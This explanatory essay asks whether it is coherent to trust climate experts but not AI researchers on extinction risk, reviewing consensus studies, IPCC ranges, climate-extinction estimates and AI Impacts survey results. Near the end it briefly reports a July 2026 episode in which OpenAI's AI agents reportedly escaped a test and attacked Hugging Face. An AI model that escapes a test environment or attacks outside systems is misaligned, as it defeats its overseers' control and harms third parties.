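# Trusting experts on some existential risks and not on others: is it coherent?

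## What is selective deference, and why is it called inconsistent?

Selective deference means relying on experts about one danger while relying much less, or not at all, on experts about another. The usual example pairs climate change with artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a reader accepts that human emissions are warming the planet because climate scientists agree that they are, though she has never run a climate model and could not find a mistake in one. In September 2026 she reads in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. She also reads that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. She dismisses both figures. Her critics call this inconsistent because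 she is no better placed to judge AI than to judge the climate.

A hazard is a possible source of large-scale harm, such as climate change, AI, nuclear war or a pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Deference means moving one's belief partly or fully towards an expert's because the expert holds it. Someone who reaches the same conclusion for other reasons agrees with the expert but does not defer. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a person who raises theirs from 1% to 4% because of Hinton's view has deferred to him a little.

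A domain expert has published work or professional experience on the hazard in question. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, who may know no more about AI or the climate than a careful reader of the news. A consensus is agreement among nearly all experts in a field on a stated claim. A survey median is the middle of the experts' answers, and it can exist without a consensus. If half of a field answers 0% and the other half 10%, the median is 5%, although no one gave that answer.

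### The parity argument

The complaint against the reader is a parity argument, an argument that two cases are alike in the respect that matters, so that whoever accepts one must accept the other. Senator Bernie Sanders gave a blunt version of its AI half on the BBC's *Newsnight*, where he said that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings; the remark comes from Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, who thinks it a bad argument. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

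1. You defer to climate scientists about warming because they know their field and you do not.
2. AI researchers know their field, and you do not.
3. AI researchers are as reliable about extinction from AI as climate scientists are about warming.
4. An AI researcher who gives an extinction estimate is asserting the same kind of thing as a climate scientist who reports warming.
5. So you should defer to AI researchers about extinction from AI.

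People who make this argument tend to state only premises 1 and 2 before drawing the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on premises 3 and 4, and those are the two that need to be tested against evidence. An engineer who knows a great deal about engines may still know little about how many people will die on the roads in thirty years.

Academic writers have compared scepticism about AI risk to climate denial for some time. Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), cites a definition of sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", and warns that denying AI risk could delay government action and do similar damage to climate denial. Severin Field makes the same comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. But Field starts from the observation that prominent AI researchers hold dramatically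 different views of the danger, so there is no consensus among AI researchers to defer to. The definition Yampolskiy cites avoids this problem only by limiting the group to people who work on AI safety, many of whom presumably chose that work because they were already worried about the danger.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes a fuller case for parity in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, a 2026 essay addressed to his own side, the left. He says that the people who put up signs declaring their belief in science are now treating AI as the right treated the climate. Climate deniers, he says, first denied the warming, then denied that humans caused it, then said it would not be so bad, then blamed China. He thinks AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, first claiming that chatbots only imitate text, then that they will never reason, then that no serious business uses them, then that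 the whole industry is a bubble. Where Al Gore pointed to rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, Bregman points to the rising length of coding task that an AI system can complete. The research group METR expresses that length as the time a skilled human would need, and by Bregman's figures it went from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. To those who suspect a sales pitch, he replies that academics with no stake in the companies have been revising their estimates in the same direction as the executives.

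Bregman's argument is better than Sanders's, because it rests on a measurement and on sceptical predictions that failed. But the measurements support a different conclusion, that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. Bregman goes on to describe the dangers of cyberattacks, help for bioterrorists and the concentration of power in a few firms, but he gives no probability of extinction. A reader could accept every point on METR's curve and still reject Hubinger's 10%, much as she can accept the carbon dioxide record without believing that warming will kill everyone. Bregman's charge applies to people who deny the trend in capabilities. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* similarly complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the subject.

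Robinson Meyer, a journalist at the climate publication Heatmap, likens researchers who warn about their employers' AI to Exxon's scientists. Robson quotes him at length in *Artificial insinuations* in order to disagree. By Meyer's account, Exxon's scientists concluded around 1980 that fossil fuels would have potentially catastrophic effects on the climate, and the company's executives later chose to mislead the public. The parallel has some force, since people seldom invent reasons to stop their own employer's business. It is weaker on concealment, because Anthropic's leaked share prospectus reportedly warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". The columnist who wrote *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) suspects that such warnings advertise the product's power. If he is right, Anthropic has a commercial motive to publicize the risk, whereas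 Exxon had one to hide it.

Critics of the AI warnings mostly dispute the premise of equal reliability. Ball believes that Hubinger and others like him are sincere, but objects that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number. He is just as scornful of the optimistic forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* raises a sharper objection, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the areas from which they expect it to come. If they fear an engineered virus, the relevant experts include virologists, and a machine-learning researcher is partly a layman. This objection counts against premise 2 as well as premise 3, but it is weaker against researchers who worry about losing control of the systems they build, because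 that worry falls within their field.

Some critics dispute the premise that both groups assert the same kind of thing. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says extinction predictions look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The Los Angeles Times column quotes him with approval. Axios offers a milder reading, in which a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The most famous joint statement by AI scientists, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of its signatories identified themselves as AI scientists,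 according to Undark. The statement is a judgement about what deserves attention, and a person can endorse it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. It gives no probability, and the numbers in the headlines are individuals' estimates.

### The directions of selective deference

Some AI researchers share the view of a reader who accepts climate science and dismisses AI extinction. Several of them argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that concern about a rogue superintelligence may itself do harm by distracting people from surveillance and disinformation. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post that collects such objections, quotes another passage in which they list climate change among the more pressing problems. Someone who sides with these researchers still trusts AI experts, but she has had to choose which ones to trust, a choice she doesn't face on warming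 because there is a scientific consensus.

Others take warnings about AI seriously but discount those about climate change. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer for The American Conservative remembers a childhood of nuclear drills and, later, predictions that climate change would wipe everyone out within ten or twenty years. Those failed predictions made him wary of the next apocalypse. He still thinks AI is far likelier than car emissions to end civilisation, and his reason is deference: "Too many people smarter than me about this topic are very worried". He does want the worried scientists to explain themselves better. But the climate claim he rejects is a forecast of extinction, which climate scientists as a body never issued, so he may be closer to them on that point than he supposes.

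Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, is a clearer case on the climate side. Cushman and Lavelle (2016), in *Steve Bannon's Trip From Climate Conspiracy Theorist to Trump's White House*, described how his website Breitbart relentlessly presented global warming as an invention of activists, university researchers and renewable-energy profiteers. By 2025 he was calling AI "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" (Salon, *Summoning the demon*), and in September 2026 he appeared at the same AI safety rally as Sanders (CBS News, *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*). But Bannon may be alarmed for religious or political reasons rather than because he trusts AI researchers. If so, he agrees with them without deferring to them, and the parity argument does not apply to him.

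Ranking AI above climate change does not prove selective deference either. Salon (2024) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to work on AI risk, calls AI "by far the biggest risk" of this century, ahead of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, adds that it is widely believed that Tallinn has made dismissive remarks about the climate, but this is hearsay. A contributor to *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses climate research to defend a similar ranking. He gives AI and biological threats a more than 20% chance of upending civilisation in the next 20 to 30 years, with outcomes as bad as the loss of half of world output, and points out that nobody who has modelled the costs of climate change has found losses that large.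 His 20% estimate is open to doubt, but he defers to the climate literature in the ordinary way.

People can also go further than the experts they claim to follow. *Bigger Existential Threat Than AI* (2023), a post on a personal blog, dismisses the AI statement as a red herring and calls climate change "the actual existential threat", which it says will shake society to its core within a few years. The blogger does not quite say that everyone will die. But on whether climate change will drive humans extinct or destroy civilisation, the MIT Climate Portal (2023) answers "almost certainly not", while warning of very severe consequences for many people if warming continues. A commenter on *Climate change problem profile*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance of direct extinction, but suspects that the general public may.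 People who do believe this are relying on the authority of climate science for a claim that climate scientists do not make.

People can also defer selectively within a single hazard, by trusting one kind of expert over another. In April 2026 Sanders convened four specialists on AI and its governance at the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four agreed that warnings such as Hinton's 10% to 20% were not overstated, and that the physicist Max Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably much higher than 20%. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%. Anyone who adopts the panel's figure has chosen specialists over generalists with a forecasting record, and needs a reason for that choice, just as the reader who trusts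 climate experts does.

Another weakness of parity as a tool of persuasion is that a person can satisfy it by trusting nobody, so an argument meant to raise someone's credence about AI risk can as easily lower their credence about warming. The columnist of The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* rejects AI doom as the successor to climate alarmism, and Robson also dismisses both. Because they treat the two hazards alike, no appeal to consistency will move them. Watts Up With That?'s *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026) turns the charge on governments, claiming that national interest leads them to overstate climate risk and understate AI risk relative to the scientific assessments. The site has long promoted climate scepticism, so its piece is evidence of how people use the charge, not of what the climate is doing.

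### Scott Alexander's own case

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accused himself of this hypocrisy in 2023. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. In the newly published results of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put it at about 0.4% and domain experts at 3%. Alexander normally allows himself to disagree with experts when their institutions have bad incentives or when they handle probabilities badly. Neither reason applied here, because the organisers had taken care over the incentives and many of the participants had proven records in this kind of reasoning.

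Alexander described two ways of responding to the disagreement. On the inside view, one considers everything, including the fact that the experts disagree, and reports the resulting credence. His stayed near 33%. On the outside view, one looks at the class of people who disagree with experts. Some of them think that the Moon landing was fake or that COVID vaccines do not work, and he wishes they would defer instead of trusting their own reasoning. It therefore seemed hypocritical to refuse to defer himself.

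Alexander eventually lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which he called the lowest figure he could bring himself to believe. Moving to 5%, the top of the tournament's range, would have meant a drop of 28 percentage points. He dropped 8 to 13, so he gave the forecasters a weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 is no movement and 1 is full deference. He held back mainly because of an account by one participant, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and had met many superforecasters who thought recent progress was hype. Alexander found it hard to defer to people after hearing their arguments and finding them poor. He also remarked, not very seriously, that he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other.

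Alexander distinguished two failures that "hypocritical" can describe. The epistemic failure is asserting that a method of reasoning is correct and then not following it. The moral failure is a lack of reciprocity, because he wants the vaccine refuser to give up a cherished opinion but will not give up his own. He made the moral point as a joke about acausal trade, the idea that people who reason alike can cooperate without contact, each by doing what he hopes the other will do. Both failures differ from holding credences that break the rules of probability, which is a narrower and more formal fault.

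The epistemic and moral failures can occur separately. A reader who trusts climate scientists and dismisses Hubinger commits the epistemic one if her rule is "believe the experts". She commits the moral one only if she also tells climate deniers to trust the science, which is why Bregman directs his criticism at people with signs in their gardens. Changing the rule can fix the epistemic failure, but the new rule needs an exception that Alexander can claim and a vaccine refuser cannot. An exception for cases where he has heard the experts' reasons and found them weak would not work, because the refuser will say that he has done the same. Alexander's own reading of the tournament suggests a candidate. The experts and the superforecasters gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as on the course of global warming, and disagreed about events that had never happened, such as an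 AI catastrophe. An exception for unprecedented events would cover AI but not vaccines, which have a long record. It would also let the climate-trusting reader discount Hubinger's 10% and, for the same reason, let Alexander discount the superforecasters' 0.4%.

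## What do climate experts agree on, and does it include extinction?

Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing the present warming, and they largely agree on a range for how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause. Experts disagree widely about how much damage that warming will do, and climate scientists as a group have never given a probability that it will end civilisation or the human species. People who make the parity argument usually compare the agreement about the cause of warming with AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, so it matters which of these claims a person means when she says she trusts climate scientists.

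### Whether humans cause the warming

The familiar 97% figure comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013). They collected 11,944 abstracts of papers published from 1991 to 2011 that matched a search for "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science rated whether each abstract endorsed or rejected the view that humans are causing the warming. Two people rated each abstract, without seeing its authors or journal. Of the abstracts, 66.4% took no position, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. The 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position.

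The raters were convinced that humans cause the warming, and they disagreed at first on a third of the endorsement ratings. To check for bias, Cook and colleagues asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. Only 14% of the authors they emailed replied, but the result was almost the same, with 97.2% endorsement among the papers that took a position. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) criticized the paper for not explaining how it kept the raters independent of one another, but said that clearing up such points would establish the study as the best estimate of the consensus.

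Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise on newer papers. They drew 3,000 abstracts at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and discarded 282 that were not about climate science. Of the remaining 2,718, only four rejected human causation. Their figure of 99.85% counts every other paper as part of the consensus, including 1,869 that took no position. Lynas and colleagues defend this by arguing that geologists seldom restate their belief in plate tectonics either, and that few people would study the effects of human-caused warming if they doubted it existed. Excluding the papers that took no position, as Cook and colleagues did, still gives 99.53%. They also searched the full set by keyword for sceptical papers and found 28, several of which attributed warming to the Sun or cosmic rays.

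A count of papers doesn't measure how many experts agree, because prolific authors appear in it many times. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed people directly. They invited 10,929 earth scientists at universities and research institutions and received 2,780 replies, about one in four. Agreement that humans are causing the warming ranged from 91% to 100% depending on how they defined expertise, and it generally rose with expertise. Among 153 respondents whose publications confirmed them as climate experts, 98.7% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. All of those with at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years said so. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but the field would be divided only if a great many of those who didn't reply disagreed.

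The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, grew more definite over the same period. *New research shows the scientific consensus has strengthened since 2009* (Harper, 2021) quotes the panel's cautious wording from 1996, "the balance of evidence suggests". By 2007 the panel called it "very likely" that human emissions had caused most of the warming, and by 2013 "extremely likely", according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". This is a consensus in the strict sense, and it concerns warming that has already happened.

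### How much warming to expect

Phrases such as "very likely" have fixed meanings in IPCC reports. On the panel's likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95%, "virtually certain" at least 99%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. The panel also has a confidence scale, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and is not numerical. Authors choose a level of confidence by judging how much evidence there is and how well the different lines of it agree. High confidence does not imply high probability, since someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

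The central quantity is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If S is the sensitivity, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one, the eventual warming is roughly

S × log₂(C / C₀).

Each doubling of CO2 therefore adds about the same amount of warming. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C for S and a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C. Before industrialisation the concentration was about 278 parts per million, so a rise to 556 would eventually cause about 3°C of warming, and a second doubling, to 1,112, would raise the total to about 6°C.

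The probability of the higher values is less settled. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the IPCC for an 18% probability that the sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That figure is hard to reconcile with the panel's own "likely" range, which leaves at most 34% of the probability outside it, above and below combined. For the 18% to be right, more than half of that remainder would have to lie above 4.5°C. Whatever the exact figure, the distribution has a longer tail on the hot side than on the cold side, and the panel does not rule out a sensitivity well above its best estimate.

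Warming also depends on how much people emit. Kemp and colleagues put the current trajectory at 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100. Several surveys have asked IPCC authors what they personally expect. In 2021, 92 of them answered a survey by the journal *Nature*, and six in ten expected at least 3°C by the end of the century. In 2024, 380 lead authors and review editors answered a survey by *The Guardian*, and 77% expected at least 2.5°C. Seth Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors for a paper published the same year and found a median expectation of 2.7°C.

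These answers depend on both physics and politics. A climate modeller knows more than a layperson about how carbon dioxide will affect the climate, but she has no special knowledge of whether India will close its coal plants or who will win the next American election. A reader therefore has good reason to defer to her about climate sensitivity, but weaker reason to do so about emissions. The same objection applied to machine-learning researchers who predict that an engineered virus will kill everyone.

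### How much damage it would do

In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts, in *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change*, how much of the world's economic output various amounts of warming would destroy. For the same warming, the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than the mainstream economists'. The economists tended to reason that most modern production happens indoors and that people would adapt. The natural scientists worried more about surprises and about ecosystems, whose services hardly appear in economic accounts. With so few respondents the exact ratio means little, but the survey shows that two groups of "climate experts" could disagree widely.

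*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), by the MIT economist Robert Pindyck, used a much larger survey to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Pindyck thought the models economists normally use for this were badly flawed, so he asked experts directly for the probability of extreme outcomes, such as a loss of 20% or more of world output, and for the emission cuts needed to prevent them. Their answers implied a social cost of $200 or more, and the climate scientists' answers implied a higher cost than the economists' did. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell by at least half, to between $80 and $100.

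Newer research has not closed the gap. John Halstead reviewed it in a 2022 report on climate change, written as background for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Models that add up the damage sector by sector put the cost of 4°C of warming at around 5% of world output. Some studies that instead estimate the effect of temperature on whole economies put it at about 25%. Halstead trusts the sector-by-sector models more, though he admits that they leave out conflict and some direct costs. In December 2025, *Nature* retracted a widely reported whole-economy study that Maximilian Kotz and colleagues had published there in 2024, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results.

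Losses of this size are relative to a future in which the climate stays the same, not to the present. If the world economy would otherwise triple by 2100, a 25% loss still leaves it more than twice as large as today, though the poorest and hottest countries could still be ruined. So even the pessimists in this dispute mostly predict that people will be poorer than they would otherwise have been. Kemp and colleagues would reply that the models provide little information about the cases that matter most. They cite the IPCC's admission that few quantitative estimates exist of the total effects of warming of 3°C or more. They also point to physical effects that could spread from one country to another. Among the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C.

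### Whether it could end civilisation or the species

Academics debate whether climate change could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction. Over half of young people worldwide worry that climate change has doomed humanity, according to *Climate change*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has called climate change an "existential threat".

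Kemp and colleagues argue for taking the possibility seriously. They say research has concentrated on warming of 1.5 and 2°C because those are the Paris Agreement's targets and because climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". The IPCC's need for consensus adds to the caution. None of its 14 special reports dealt with catastrophic climate change. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 discussed the more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

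They have four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as war or epidemics. It could also strain so many systems at once that food supply, finance and government fail together, much as the 2008 financial crisis spread from bank to bank and country to country. And a hotter world might be unable to recover from a disaster it would otherwise survive, such as a nuclear war.

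Most of these are reasons to expect a global catastrophe, and extinction is a much more extreme outcome. Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability that a quarter of the world's population dies and systems such as food are severely disrupted. A quarter is well above the 10% threshold used in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but some six billion people would still be alive. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from past societies is difficult to apply to a world with global trade and modern farming. They give no probability of extinction, and they describe the damage as subject to "deep uncertainty", where nobody knows the odds or even the full list of possible outcomes.

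In the 80,000 Hours profile, Benjamin Hilton puts the chance of warming severe enough to cause extinction directly at less than 1 in 1,000,000. He starts from a deliberately extreme case in which people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover, about 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon on the highest estimate he found. That would raise carbon dioxide to about 2,000 parts per million and warm the planet by about 7°C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9°C. He then adds a disputed mechanism, the breakup of the clouds that shade the oceans, which brings the warming to roughly 13°C. Outdoor work in the tropics would then be impossible for most of the year, and one expert he consulted guessed that hundreds of millions of people would die. But much of the land would stay habitable and people could still grow food in many places, so Hilton concludes that humanity would survive.

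Halstead similarly argues that the most plausible route to extinction would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate. Models suggest that this would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than recoverable fossil fuels could produce. He also notes that the Earth has been more than 17°C hotter in the past without all life dying out. After building several models, he struggled to get his estimate of the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

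Both men think the larger danger is indirect. Climate change might, for instance, lead to a war between great powers. Halstead's best guess for indirect existential catastrophe is also about 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000. Hilton's is about 1 in 10,000, based on the assumption that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude above the direct one. His argument doesn't establish that ratio, since knowing whether heat alone could kill everyone tells us little about whether drought could lead India and Pakistan to nuclear war. These numbers are careful guesses, and they can change a lot when reconsidered. An earlier version of the profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000, so the direct figure later fell a hundredfold and the indirect one tenfold.

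Both sides discuss the cloud mechanism, which comes from a single modelling study. Kemp and colleagues treat it as the kind of surprise that deserves more research, whereas Hilton uses it to build a worst case and finds that people would survive even that. The two sides also read the fossil record differently. Halstead stresses that hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster in the last 145 million years, but he accepts that they did earlier, when most of the great extinctions happened.

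A more important disagreement is about unknown factors. Hilton argues that these should mostly cancel out, because some will make the warming worse than expected and others milder. This is reasonable for temperature but weaker for damage, if damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose that damage rises with the cube of warming, and that warming of 2°C and 4°C are equally likely. The average warming of 3°C would do 27 units of damage, but the average damage is 36 units, because 2°C does 8 and 4°C does 64. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected harm even when the errors in temperature balance. It raises the risk of extinction by much less if Hilton is right that people would survive even the hottest plausible case. So Kemp and colleagues have a strong argument for studying the worst cases, while Hilton and Halstead have the stronger argument about direct extinction. Neither side has much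 evidence on the indirect risk.

### The missing survey

None of these low figures comes from a climate scientist. Hilton was a research analyst who had earlier worked for the British government and done some research in economics and physics. Halstead wrote his report for a philosopher's book, though expert reviewers commented on it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two philosophers, MacAskill and Toby Ord, for the view that the direct risk is very low. The other side of the dispute includes climate scientists, such as Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, but they declined to give a number.

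80,000 Hours says that "most scientists" think direct extinction from climate change is close to impossible. That is probably true, and the MIT Climate Portal takes much the same view, but the 80,000 Hours profile cites no survey to support it. There appears to be no published survey that asked climate scientists for the probability of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives experts' estimates where they are available, including the answers of 2,778 researchers on AI, but it has nothing comparable for climate change. Kemp and colleagues don't mention such a survey either, though their paper is about what is missing from the field. Both could have overlooked one, but it would probably have attracted a lot of attention.

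The common comparison between climate experts' and AI experts' views on extinction therefore lacks a climate figure. People usually compare the 97% of climate experts who agree about the cause of past warming with the probability that some AI researcher assigns to a future catastrophe. The first number is the share of experts who accept a claim, while the second is how confident one expert is in a different claim. The missing climate figure doesn't mean that climate scientists put the risk of extinction at zero. If someone did survey them, their answers might be as scattered as those Nordhaus received about economic damage.

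A reader who wants a climate estimate to compare with the AI estimates currently has to rely on people like Hilton and Halstead, who both consider AI a greater threat to humanity's survival than climate change. If she quotes their low figure for climate but dismisses the same people as alarmists about AI, she is deferring selectively within a single group of experts. She cannot justify this by saying that climate science is the more mature field, because her estimate did not come from climate scientists.

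## What do surveys of AI researchers show about extinction risk?

AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, have answered survey questions about extinction several times. In the largest surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, is 5% or 10%. The answers vary too widely to amount to a consensus, and most of the invited researchers did not reply.

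### The 2023 survey

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's October 2023 survey. The group wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and about 15% (2,778 people) took part.

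Nearly all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they assumed that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided a total probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three wordings of this question at random, which differed in the cause or period they named.

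| Question | Exact words that differ | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred years | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

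On the general wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers, and nobody can answer below 0% to offset them. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%. Without the two highest answers, the median falls to 3.5% and the mean to 5.5%.

The median survey answer shows what a typical AI researcher believes. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researchers are right and trusts them all equally. If one doctor puts the risk of an operation at 1% and another at 31%, a patient who trusts both equally should estimate it at about 16%. But extreme answers can strongly affect the mean. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential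 Risk and P(doom)?*, and one such answer adds about as much to the mean as twenty answers of 5%.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian financial press, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general wording, the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three wordings, 1,489 people answered; 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

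The median rose from 5% to 10% in a little over a year, but opinion moved much less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers lie between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the respondents say 10% or more. Across the three wordings, the share who said 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. The mean on the general wording rose by only two percentage points.

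The answers were more than a year and a half old when the results appeared. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the survey alongside an episode in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Researchers may be more worried now, but the survey can't show this because they answered it before that episode.

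In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He says a non-expert can usually trust a consensus, but here the field "can't agree on anything". He is right that there is no single number to defer to. But about three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, which is a thousand times Halstead's estimate of the direct extinction risk from climate change. The comparison is rough, because Halstead considered only extinction and built models to reach his figure, while the AI researchers also considered disempowerment and mostly gave quick judgements. Still, the survey shows that researchers can disagree enormously about the size of a risk while most of them consider it far from negligible.

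### How much depends on the wording

Newspapers reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But none of the questions was about extinction alone. The 5% also covered permanent disempowerment, which could mean that people survive but never again control their own future. That outcome fits the usual definition of existential risk, but it isn't what most readers take from such a headline. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. There is some evidence that it was only a small part, because several respondents wrote in other outcomes.

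The answers to the different wordings are also inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet the loss-of-control wording had the higher median. Different people answered the two wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the four-point difference in the share of people who gave at least 10% is small enough to be due to chance.

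The gap between the general wording and the five-outcome question is harder to explain. The mean was 16.2% on the general wording but 9% on the five-outcome question, even though the latter assumes that extremely capable machines will exist. Taken literally, these averages imply that AI is more dangerous if it never becomes that capable. More probably, people give a bad outcome less weight when they must divide 100% among five possibilities than when they consider it by itself. Some respondents may also not consider disempowerment "extremely bad".

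Forecasts of when AI will overtake people vary even more with the wording. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions as the first limitation of its work, and says it uses several wordings to expose such problems. The medians for catastrophe, however, were 5% or 10% under all four wordings. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers put the risk in the single or low double digits than that they believe any particular figure.

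A more serious doubt is that people who say 5% may mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers.

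That reply deals well with careless rounding, but it is less convincing about respondents who had no number in mind until they saw the form, because an example might shift their answers far in either direction. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

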